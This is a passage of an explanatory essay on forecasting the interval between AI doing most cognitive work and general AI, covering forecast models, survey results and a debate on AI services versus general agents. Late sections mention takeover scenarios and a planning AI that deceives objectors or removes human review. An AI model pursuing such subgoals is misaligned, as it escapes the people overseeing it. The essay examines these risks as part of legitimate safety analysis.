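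A forecaster can apply the same formula to the lag. Suppose people would need 12 years without AI's help to get from systems that can do most cognitive work to general AI. If AI doubles the speed of research at the start and multiplies it by ten at the end, the lag is about three years. If the speed-up stays at two throughout, the lag is six years.

The human-only years are very uncertain. To get the figure of 19, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that people need 10 years of research to build AI that matches a typical researcher at a leading company, and 5 more to match the best one. Those 5 extra years multiply the total by 1.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland defined the next step as twice as large, so it multiplies the total by 1.5 twice, from 15 years to 33.75, which adds about 19 years. If matching the best researcher took 10 years instead of 5, the same rule would give 60 years for the next step.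 Their 80% range for this step is 2.3 to 380 years, and for the last step it is 2.4 to a million years.

They also had to guess the speed-ups. They thought a superhuman coder might make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only 5 times faster, because researchers would still have to decide what to try next and wait for experiments to finish.

Measuring the lag in human-only years, meaning the years the remaining research would take people working without AI, lets forecasters agree about how hard that research is even if they disagree about how much AI will help. But once AI does much of the research, nobody can observe how long people would have taken alone. The unit also assumes a fixed number of researchers and chips, so a year would represent a different amount of research at a company that later doubled its research staff.

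### Mistakes in the conversion

A small error in the assumed speed-up can change a forecast a lot. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the first superhuman coder would arrive. One of their two methods divided the remaining progress into seven gaps and measured each in months at the 2024 pace. Lifland's median estimates included 18 months for AI to handle longer tasks, 6 for it to work without outside feedback and about 7 for it to become fast and cheap enough. His estimates for all seven gaps add up to about three and a half years, before accounting for any speed-up from AI.

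Their code overstated that help. If AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, they intended the factor to be 1.87 halfway through, but the code used 3.06. The bug changed the median date by about nine months. Lifland also revised the model in May 2025 to better account for diminishing returns, which moved the median later by 13 months in one version and 8 months in the other.

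The group replaced both forecasts in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says the old forecast of the superhuman coder's arrival wrongly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast for ever. Improvements become harder to find, so the extra speed wears off. Correcting this and assuming smaller speed-ups from early AI moved the date about two years later. Counting the computing power that experiments need added another year. Assuming slower growth in companies' chips and staff added one more, and so did changes to other estimates.

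The new model also changed the forecast for how the research speed-up grows afterwards. In the old model, each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, if only better judgement about which experiments to run drove further gains, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take a little over three years at the old ratio and about 26 years at the new one.

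Actual progress in the new model is faster than that because companies also add chips and automate more coding. The new model's median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is still longer than the old model's, though it gives a 38% chance that progress will be at least as fast as the old median. Most of the difference comes from the estimate of how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments.

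### From half of the work to nearly all of it

In February 2026, the AI testing organisation METR published a much simpler model by Thomas Kwa. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. One of them, the automation velocity *v*, sets how quickly AI goes from doing half of AI research to doing nearly all of it. If *K* is effective compute and *H* is the amount at which AI can do half of the tasks, the automated share is

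*f* = 1 / (1 + (*H*/*K*)^*v*)

When *K* equals *H*, the share is 50%. For the share to reach 73%, effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/*v*), where e is about 2.72. Kwa put 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2, based on other models and on asking people. The table shows how much effective compute has to grow after the share reaches 50%.

| Share of AI research automated | Growth needed if 1/*v* = 1.5 | Growth needed if 1/*v* = 4.2 |
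|---|---|---|
| 73% | 4.5 times | 67 times |
| 95% | 83 times | about 230,000 times |
| 99% | about 1,000 times | about 240 million times |

At the model's pace for early 2026, algorithms become five times as efficient each year and companies use 2.6 times as much computing power, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that pace continued, AI would take between 1.7 and 4.8 years to go from doing half of the work to doing 95%, and between 2.7 and 7.5 years to go from half to 99%.

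The pace changes in the model because people move to the tasks that AI can't do and growth in chips slows after 2029. When AI does 99% of the tasks, each remaining task gets 100 times as many people as it would without AI. With typical values from METR's model, this makes research only about 2.5 times as productive, because research also needs computing power and extra people get in each other's way.

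The share never reaches 100%. Kwa chose this as a cautious assumption, but it makes the lag infinite for anyone who defines general AI as AI that can do every task. A forecaster who wants to use the curve has to pick a threshold such as 95%, and the table shows how much a slightly higher threshold can lengthen the lag.

Kwa's curve describes AI research, but a forecaster could use the same shape for all cognitive work with a different *v*. This assumes that *v* is constant along the whole curve. The last few per cent of tasks might instead depend on one missing ability, such as learning from months of experience. Those tasks could then remain unautomated for years, however much computing power was added, and all become automatable at once when somebody developed that ability.

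### Doublings of world output

An advantage of using economic growth is that statisticians already measure it. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that AI would transform the world gradually, because developers can build a slightly worse version of general AI first, and that version would already make the economy grow almost as fast. He proposed calling progress slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and many others have since used this test.

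Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% at present. If output grows by 10%, 20%, 25% and 30% in the four years from 2031 to 2034, it more than doubles. If it then grows by 50% in 2035 and 100% in 2036, progress is slow by Christiano's test. If output instead grows by 3% a year through 2035 and then doubles in 2036, progress is fast.

The test shows only the order of the two doublings, but a forecaster could use the time between them as a measure of the lag. In the first history, the four-year doubling ends one year before the one-year doubling begins.

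Historically, a fast doubling of world output has almost always followed a slower one. AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two likely cases, both before 3000 BC. Output took centuries or millennia to double then, so they are weak evidence about what AI will do within a decade.

The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises the possibility that AI improves gradually while its effect on output appears suddenly, because AI starts as a small part of the economy. In a reply to the post, a reader calculated when this would happen if AI could substitute perfectly for people. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year. Total output doubles in one year, from 200 to 400, when AI output grows from 100 to 300. Four years before AI output reached 100, it was only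 about 1, so total output rose from 101 to 200 over those four years. This is just short of doubling, and a little growth in human output would make up the difference.

If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is 12.5, because the total then goes from 112.5 to 225. The total grew by only 12.5% in the four years before, so progress counts as fast. If AI output doubles each year, total output never quite doubles within a year through AI alone. The result of Christiano's test therefore depends mostly on whether AI output grows more or less than threefold a year, even if AI's abilities improve smoothly.

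Researchers can also roughly convert output into the share of work that AI could do. Davidson noted that world output was about $100 trillion a year and that about half of it went to workers, so automating 20% of their work would be worth around $10 trillion a year. He considered defining his interval by economic growth, from 5% a year to 30%, which would have been easier to measure. He used the share of tasks AI could do instead, because AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks delayed their effect on output.

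Kokotajlo objects more strongly to using economic output to measure the lag. Growth is an effect of what AI can do, and comes only after firms have put AI to use. He cares about when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks this could easily happen before growth accelerates. The abilities that let an AI system gain power may differ from those that make an economy grow, and the two may take different amounts of time to have an effect. As a precedent, he points out that European powers dominated the world's oceans by 1700, well before growth in world output picked up in the nineteenth century.

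He also describes cases in which output is a misleading measure of how fast AI is improving. If firms take years to adopt new systems, AI could improve gradually while growth jumped from 3% a year to 300%. Conversely, the first human-level AI might arrive suddenly but cost $10,000 per hour of thought, so output would rise slowly as the price fell. Christiano was not persuaded and still expected growth to accelerate first, partly because companies would develop and deploy AI products much faster than earlier technologies.

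Output is also a weak measure of AI's ability because goods that AI can't make cheaply come to dominate the total. Suppose people spend half their money on things that AI makes ten times cheaper, and always buy everything in the same proportions. Their usual purchases now cost 55% of the old price, so the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes those things 10,000 times cheaper instead, the money buys 2.0 times as much, so a further thousandfold improvement in AI raises measured output by only about 10%.

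Unlike effective compute or human-only years, economic output reflects laws, habits and the cost of reorganising firms. It is therefore useful for estimating when AI will change the economy, but a poor guide to when work becomes automatable. A forecaster who dates the start event by faster growth and the end event by what AI can do could report a negative lag just because firms are slow to adopt AI.

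## Working out the lag from forecasts

Most forecasters publish a median date for each milestone, the date by which they think it is as likely as not to have happened. They rarely publish an estimate of the time between two milestones. For AI milestones, subtracting one median from the other usually overestimates the lag.

Ryan Greenblatt forecasts two milestones in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). The first is parity in AI research, when the leading AI company would lose more by going back to the AI of 2020 than by losing all its human researchers and programmers. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median dates for the two are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between them, if parity comes before 2035, is about 1.75 years.

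### Why the medians don't subtract

Suppose the start event comes after one wait, and the end event comes after a second wait that begins when the first ends. The second wait is the lag. Each wait lasts 1, 2 or 6 years, with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%, and the two lengths are independent. For each combination of waits, the table shows when the end event comes and how likely the combination is.

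| | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start event in year 1** | year 2 (16%) | year 3 (8%) | year 7 (16%) |
| **Start event in year 2** | year 3 (8%) | year 4 (4%) | year 8 (8%) |
| **Start event in year 6** | year 7 (16%) | year 8 (8%) | year 12 (16%) |

Each wait has a 60% chance of lasting two years or less, so its median is two years. The end event comes by year 4 only if both waits are that short, which has a 36% chance (60% × 60%). One long wait delays it until year 7 or later. The chance that it has happened by year 7 is 68%, so its median date is year 7. The start event's median date is year 2. Subtracting one median date from the other gives five years, but the median lag is two years.

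The medians are five years apart, but the lag has only a 40% chance of lasting at least three years, so the gap between the medians makes Ngo's claim look more likely to be true than it is.

The error arises because the waits are skewed to the right, with the longest wait, six years, much further from the median than the shortest, one year. If the waits were 1, 5 or 6 years, with the same chances, the median lag would be five years. But the median dates would be years 5 and 7, so subtracting them would give only two years. With symmetric waits of 1, 2 or 3 years, subtracting gives the right answer.

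Forecasts of AI milestones tend to be heavily skewed to the right, because forecasters who expect a milestone soon usually still allow that it could take decades. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave dates for an Automated Coder, the AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human software engineers.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
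|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's 10% date is less than three years before his median, and his 90% date is more than 40 years after it. If the distribution of the wait from an Automated Coder to general AI is similarly skewed, subtracting his medians will overstate the wait.

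Subtracting one mean date from the other does give the mean lag. In the example, each wait has a mean of 3.2 years, so the mean dates are 3.2 and 6.4 years away. But the mean is infinite for anyone who thinks general AI might never arrive. A forecaster with a computer model can avoid this problem by recording the lag in each simulated future and taking the median of those lags, much as Davidson did for his interval. Someone who has only the two published medians can't work out the median lag.

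### When an early start goes with a short lag

Greenblatt also expects the gap to be smaller if parity comes early, for instance in mid-2028. This fits his expectation that growth in computing power will begin to slow within about three years, as companies run into limits on chip production or investment. If parity comes late, the remaining progress to top-expert-dominating AI would probably happen during that slowdown.

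The example can include such a link. Suppose the chances for the lag now depend on when the start event comes.

| Start event | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 6 years | Median lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1 year |
| Year 2 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2 years |
| Year 6 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 6 years |

Over all three cases, the lag still has a 40% chance of lasting one year, a 20% chance of lasting two and a 40% chance of lasting six. The median dates are still years 2 and 7. A forecaster with these beliefs could report a lag of five years (the difference between the median dates), two years (the overall median lag) or one year (the median lag if the start event comes within two years).

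Greenblatt's figure of 1.75 years is conditional in this way, because it applies only if parity comes before 2035. It leaves out futures in which parity comes later, where he thinks the gap is longer. So some of the difference between 1.75 and 3.5 years probably comes from this condition, and skew accounts for the rest.

Kokotajlo doubts that early arrival goes with a short gap. If he is right and it goes with a long gap instead, the top and bottom rows of odds in the table swap places. The median lag is then six years after an early start and one year after a late one, but the median dates are still years 2 and 7. Two forecasters could therefore publish the same median dates and hold opposite views about how much time people will have before general AI arrives if AI automates most cognitive work soon.

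Someone who accepts Greenblatt's link and is preparing for an early start should plan for a lag shorter than the overall median. An early start would then leave less time to prepare for general AI, both before the start event and after it.

### Sixty-nine years between two similar questions

The best-known gap between two forecasts of this kind comes from a survey of AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers that 2,778 of them gave in autumn 2023. All had published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals during the previous year. The survey had two questions about when AI would outperform people at everything:

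- **High-level machine intelligence** exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labour** comes when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both definitions concerned feasibility rather than adoption, and excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116.

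An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Full automation should therefore come at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence, if not earlier. Someone who treated high-level machine intelligence as the arrival of general AI, and full automation as the date when AI could do people's jobs, would conclude from the forecasts that general AI comes first by 69 years.

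The 69 years are the difference between two groups' average forecasts, not an estimate that anyone in the survey gave. Grace and colleagues put the two questions to different random groups, and 1,714 people answered the first and 774 the second. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves for each group, and took the year in which the average reached 50% as that group's forecast.

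That distance also depends on the probability at which they read the curves. The 10% dates were 2027 and 2037, only ten years apart.

Like the 2023 survey, the similar surveys of 2016 and 2022 put full automation more than 60 years after high-level machine intelligence. The median date for high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 round. The date for full automation moved from 2164 in the 2022 round to 2116 in the 2023 round. The gap therefore shrank from 104 years to 69 in one year, and that 35-year change is longer than most forecasts of the whole wait for general AI.

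Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to estimate dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. They may also have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks, or answered about adoption despite the instructions.

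The survey can't separate these causes because the two groups' questions differed in several ways at once. Part of the gap reflects a real difference in what respondents were picturing if the main cause is physical work, but the gap isn't evidence about AI if the main cause is the order of the questions.

A second experiment in the same survey better isolates the effect of wording. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The others gave the probability that it would happen by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Taking the start date from the first format and the end date from the second could therefore produce a 17-year lag even if both dates were for the same event.

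The survey is also three years old, and some of its forecasts now look wrong. The combined forecast put the solution of a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away, but OpenAI reported a proof for one of them, Navier–Stokes, about three years later. When respondents named jobs that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose computer and mathematical work. Their dates are a poor guide now, but the effect of wording on their answers is still a reason for caution when calculating a lag from two separate questions.

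### The dated forecasts of 2026

Smaller groups of forecasters have since published dates for more precise milestones. The later milestones are close to general AI, but the earlier ones concern AI research or coding, so none of the groups directly forecasts when AI will be able to do most cognitive work.

The Automated Coder covers a single kind of work. Lifland and colleagues forecast it partly from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help. In the simplest version of the method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The quantity that doubles then has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes

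log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings,

or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The starting value is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey, but a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low. With an uplift of 1.2 and the other two estimates unchanged, the date moves to about May 2029. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue and from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods.

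If law, accounting and medicine take longer to automate than coding, the lag will be shorter than the time from an Automated Coder to general AI. That interval is still informative, and Lifland has forecast it directly. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance within three years. His computer model had given 26% and 43%. He raised both because the model doesn't account for the ways AI could help design and make chips, or for the automation of the wider economy.

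At the same time, he moved his median date for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because he suspected the model had unknown mistakes. His view of chips shortened the wait after that milestone. A reader who saw only his two final dates couldn't have separated the two adjustments.

In her Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra expects machines to be able to continue AI research without people, however slowly, within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years, and within one more year human researchers would only get in the way. Redwood Research gives her median dates as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. Production includes chip factories and power plants, so the later milestone requires robots as well as cognitive skill, and general AI could come well before it.

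Greenblatt's medians are early 2031 for parity in AI research and late 2034 for a milestone that covers both AI production and winning wars. In a comment on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he said his views were close to Lifland's, but with an earlier date for the Automated Coder and a later one for top-expert-dominating AI. Forecasters who roughly agree on both dates can still differ about the lag, because small disagreements in opposite directions add up.

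The newest forecasts are much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A company with this AI would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, which they say could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. They attributed a 1.7-times speed-up to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

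A forecast of the end event alone can set an upper limit on the lag. If most cognitive work was not yet automatable on 10 November 2026 and top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028, the lag must be under 14 months. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance to arrival before 2028 should give at least a 50% chance to a lag under 14 months. The limit does not apply if most cognitive work was already automatable on 10 November 2026.

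Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026) gives a central estimate of 2031–34 for AI that can do knowledge work and software engineering, and a median of 2038–48 for AI that brings an economic revolution. The gap between the two could be anywhere from 4 to 17 years. Part of it may be the time firms take to adopt AI, since the later milestone is a change in the economy.

| Forecast | Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Time between them | Condition on speed |
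|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2026 | Parity in AI research, early 2030 | Parity in AI production, mid-2032 | About 2.5 years between medians | None stated |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Parity in AI research, early 2031 | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 3.5 years between medians; median gap 1.75 years if parity comes before 2035 | Ordinary regulation, but mostly no aggressive slowdown |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder, mid-2032 | Superintelligence | 60% chance of under 3 years | Unclear at the time |
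| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, probably 2027 | Top-expert-dominating AI, 35–65% before 2028 | No separate figure | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

The August dates for the Automated Coder assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecasts make nearly the same assumption. Greenblatt says he may have been wrong to leave out aggressive policy responses. Combining a start date from the AI Futures Project with an end date from a forecast that allows for pauses would probably give too long a lag, even if both forecasts were perfect.

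All these forecast dates are also changing quickly. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave mid-2028, and by August his median was November 2027. Subtracting a start date published in August from an end date published in January would mostly measure how much forecasts had changed between those months.

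Other observers have not moved as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI experts had predicted too little progress, superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) even less, and leaders of AI companies slightly too much. Todd's results concern the pace of progress up to a given date, so a forecaster who did badly on that measure, and who is badly wrong about when both events will happen, could still be right about the time between them.

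### How to ask for the lag

A survey should ask the same people about both events and about the interval between them. For example, it could ask, "Suppose AI has just become able to do most cognitive work. How long will it be until general AI exists?" Metaculus has asked for intervals of this kind, but forecasters who write about AI don't usually volunteer them. One commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expected AI to strictly outperform people on virtual projects in two to four years, "with human parity somewhat before that", but didn't say how long before.

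Asking each forecaster for the lag after a start event in 2028, 2032 and 2040 would show whether they expect an earlier start to go with a shorter lag. It would also help to ask half the group how likely general AI is to arrive within a given number of years of the start event, and the other half how many years it would take to reach a given probability, because this choice of wording doubled the estimated wait in the 2023 survey. If the two halves give very different lags, the survey should report both.

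The question has to define both events using the same rules on quality, price and access. Mowshowitz lists six things people may mean by AI timelines, from a system with particular abilities to the point at which human decisions no longer matter. Respondents who choose their own meanings will be answering different questions.

A survey should also specify carefully what conditions its forecasts assume. Forecasters could assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, or they could predict what will really happen, including wars, laws and pauses. Either way, the condition should cover the whole period up to general AI, because a pause after the start event would lengthen the lag.

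Many question formats don't allow "never" as an answer. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents had to name the year by which each event would have a 90% chance of happening. Someone who thought an event had a 20% chance of never happening could not answer truthfully. The curves that Grace and colleagues fitted also rise to 100% eventually, so they treat "never" as "very late". Some people do think "never" is possible. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a median of 50 years for AI that can sustain itself without people, along with a 10 or 20% chance that it will never exist.

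The answers must also allow general AI to come first. The simplest way to cover everything is to ask the forecaster to divide 100% among all the possible outcomes. One set of answers might look like this:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| General AI comes before AI can do most cognitive work | 10% |
| General AI follows in under 1 year | 25% |
| It follows in 1 to 3 years | 25% |
| It follows in 3 to 10 years | 20% |
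| It follows in more than 10 years | 8% |
| AI can do most cognitive work, but general AI never arrives | 7% |
| Neither event ever happens | 5% |

For this forecaster, the chance that AI can do most cognitive work at least three years before general AI exists is 20% + 8% + 7%, or 35%. Excluding futures in which neither event happens, it is 35/95, or about 37%. Her median lag is between one and three years, and she doesn't need to forecast a date for either event to work out any of these figures.

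If the forecaster also gives dates, the interviewer can check them against her intervals. In the example with waits of 1, 2 or 6 years, her answers are consistent even though her median dates are years 2 and 7 and her median lag is two years. An interviewer who compared only the medians might wrongly ask her to correct them. A better check is to combine her chances for the start date with her chances for the lag and show her the end dates that follow. If she thinks the two waits are independent, her chance of general AI by year 4 should be 36%, so if she had said 60%, she would have to change one of her answers.

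## Reasons to expect a long lag, a short one or none

A forecaster assigning probabilities to possible lags needs a reason to put more on ten years than on one. People have argued for long lags, short ones and negative ones. Many of them have different events in mind, so arguments that seem to conflict can both be right.

### Plenty of data but no general reasoning

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo suggests that a lag is possible because deep learning may master jobs with plentiful data, such as law or driving, without learning to reason in general ways.

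Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report, suggested that services might make up for weak reasoning by practising in good simulators or pooling the experience of many copies. Developers could also try many designs and keep the best. A service could learn from millions of contracts, far more than the few thousand a lawyer may read in a career.

Ngo's lag starts when AI services can do most of the jobs on a list and ends when a single system does nearly all cognitive tasks. His argument works only if AI can do most jobs without general reasoning but needs it to do nearly all tasks.

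Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, doubts that AI can do most jobs before general AI arrives. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he recalls a biologist who said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem for deep learning. Patel agrees that a company could train a model to do it, but he points out that the next lab prepares its slides differently, and that the biologist has many other small tasks that also change from day to day. She can learn each one from a few words of feedback. He concludes that nobody can automate even one whole job by training a fixed set of skills in advance.

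Patel thinks AI can't automate most jobs until it can learn on the job, and that this ability is also what general AI is missing. If he is right, the lag would be short. He also defines general AI as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, which is already close to automating most cognitive work.

The disagreement is partly about how repetitive jobs are. Suppose AI instantly does all the work that resembles past cases but can't learn the rest. If such work takes up 85% of a lawyer's hours, the job passes Ngo's speed test, which requires the time to fall below a quarter of what it was. If it takes up 60%, the job fails. Patel requires complete automation, so the job fails his standard in both cases.

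An updated version of Ngo's argument would replace "plenty of data" with "easy to check". In 2026 Redwood Research forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. The forecast covered only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, and for 90% reliability the task length fell to hours or days. Automatic checks let a company give its models a lot of practice, but the work of a speechwriter, consultant or chief executive is hard to check automatically. Coding might therefore be automated long before most cognitive work, but that delay would come before the lag starts.

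### Whether anyone would want a general agent

Drexler expects general agents to come late because services leave little practical demand for them and because they are harder to build. He accepts that some people will try to build them out of curiosity and long-standing ambition. But he says they require "conceptual breakthroughs", whereas services grow out of the step-by-step automation of research. If a breakthrough made general agents possible, developers could use the same technology to improve their services.

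His start event requires more than the automation of most cognitive work, because the collection must be able to develop a service for any task. His end event is an agent that modifies itself and pursues its own goals in the world. His point about demand therefore gives no reason to expect a long wait for a general system that only does what its users ask, because plenty of people would buy one.

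Demand for agents may be stronger than Drexler suggests. He considers it possible, or even likely, that people will build agents with open-ended goals such as making as much money as they can. Ngo describes how a company could end up with such an agent without intending to. Once AI gives better strategic advice than the chief executive and carries out plans better than the staff, keeping people involved only slows the company down. The company then merges its AI services into one system that makes the decisions, perhaps with a goal like maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this scenario is dangerous and thinks it more relevant than other threats.

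In Ngo's example, as in Drexler's account, AI services come before general AI, since the company merges its services only after they outperform people. But the lag may be short, because a company that removes its slow human managers gains an advantage over competitors that keep them.

### Time to prepare

The length of the lag matters to Drexler because he thinks people could use it for "unopposed preparation", making the world safe from general agents before a hostile one exists. If AI services far more skilled than humans are available by then, he suggests using them to test attacks against defences in simulations that deliberately favour the attacker. People could then build the defences that held up, give them far more resources than they seemed to need, and watch for physical threats. An agent that appeared later could be extremely intelligent and still unable to take over.

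The time available for preparation is shorter than the lag, because preparation can't start until services become superhuman. If AI can do most cognitive work in 2029, services become superhuman in 2032 and a general agent follows in 2033, the lag is four years but only one year is available for preparation.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, could not see why there would be any lag between superhuman AI services and general agents. Once services were good enough at developing AI systems, somebody could hire them to design a general agent, or connect several services to make one. The two would then arrive almost together. Dai also noted that in his section on preparation, Drexler argues only that the services *can* come first, which doesn't mean they will do so by a wide margin.

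Drexler argues that people have no motive to build AI agents because agents offer nothing that AI services don't. Dai replied that some people would find it very attractive to take over the world before anyone had prepared.

In a public comment thread with Dai, Shah guessed that Drexler would deny that an agent could do so, because the services around it would be about as capable. Shah himself expected unified agents to work better. Dai was puzzled that Drexler described a special defence against agents at length, since a world whose police and armies already use services wouldn't need one if agents were no more capable than services. Shah replied that the section was a response to the many readers, including himself, who had kept telling Drexler that agents would outperform services.

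Shah also gave his own reason to expect a delay. The methods of the time produced systems that planned only over a limited period, and nobody knew how to make one that planned over very long periods. Connecting limited services wouldn't obviously help. For example, one service could think for an hour and write a plan, and another could carry out the next step. Together they might be generally intelligent, but Shah thought they wouldn't develop the dangerous subgoals people expect of a long-term planner, such as gaining resources or preventing anyone from interfering.

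Dai asked what would happen if someone told the planning service to cure cancer. The plan might involve deceiving people who would object, or even killing everyone, and a person in a hurry might remove the human review step. Shah conceded that he had put the point wrongly and that dangerous subgoals could appear in the plan, but he thought they would be easier to find and correct there than inside a single agent.

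Shah and Dai made less progress on whether general agents need a breakthrough that services don't. Shah shared Drexler's intuition that long-term planning is unusually hard, but said he didn't really know why he had it. Dai thought most of the sections Shah recommended showed at best that agents wouldn't come *before* services. Only one seemed to argue that agents would come later, on the grounds that someone would have to integrate all the abilities into one agent. Dai asked why integration should add much work if a planner, an executor and an internet connection were enough.

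Shah answered that Drexler wouldn't call this combination a general agent. Both had in mind a system that developers optimise as a whole, so that all of its intelligence serves one long-term goal. Shah agreed that the point was crucial and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

The dispute depends heavily on what counts as the arrival of general AI. If general AI is any system that can do nearly all cognitive tasks, the planner and executor might qualify on the day someone connects them, and Dai's objection is hard to answer. If it has to be an agent that developers have optimised as a whole for a long-term goal, there could be a real delay. Shah could imagine such an agent coming from reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, if the training environment were complex enough to require long-term planning. AI companies now pay for many training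 environments, though the examples in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets rather than to plan over decades.

Another commenter thought Drexler was relying on restricted access. Senior officials might keep the strategic planning services for themselves, while the public got services for driving, translation and aircraft design that nobody could easily turn into an agent. This works only if responsible organisations are well ahead of everyone else, an assumption the commenter considered one of the weakest parts of the analysis. Restricted access would also make the lag depend on whether the start event counts services that organisations keep private.

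### One system in place of many

Services might also merge because merging is efficient. Ngo points out that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, it would probably cost less to put them in one system. The system would be better still if it could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, because nobody would have to retrain it. Ngo thinks a system with this ability is the general AI that safety researchers usually worry about, and no longer a service in Drexler's sense.

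Ngo also argues that people are bad at deciding where to divide the work. In Drexler's model each service does a known task, so somebody has to decide what that task is and how the service passes its results to other services. Nobody understands thinking well enough to make these choices optimally. Ngo says that even on the fairly simple tasks of 2019, systems that learned a whole task from start to finish were beating systems whose parts people had designed.

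Drexler disagrees about the effect of competition. He expects developers who optimise a system for a job to remove whatever doesn't help with it, making the system more specialised. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he says that, as he anticipated, AI systems with many components have become dominant and coordinating them has become central.

That trend is compatible with Ngo's argument. The components of such a system are often copies of one general model with different instructions and tools, so they share the same faculties even though they do different work. Shah took a view between the two. For any given task, he expected people to first build a system from separate parts, then gradually replace it with an integrated one as computing power, data and models grew.

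Ngo's argument assumes that the end event requires a single system. It gives a reason to expect little delay between when AI systems can jointly do nearly all cognitive tasks and when one system can. It doesn't show how quickly AI will progress from most tasks to nearly all of them, which could still take decades.

### AI that does the research

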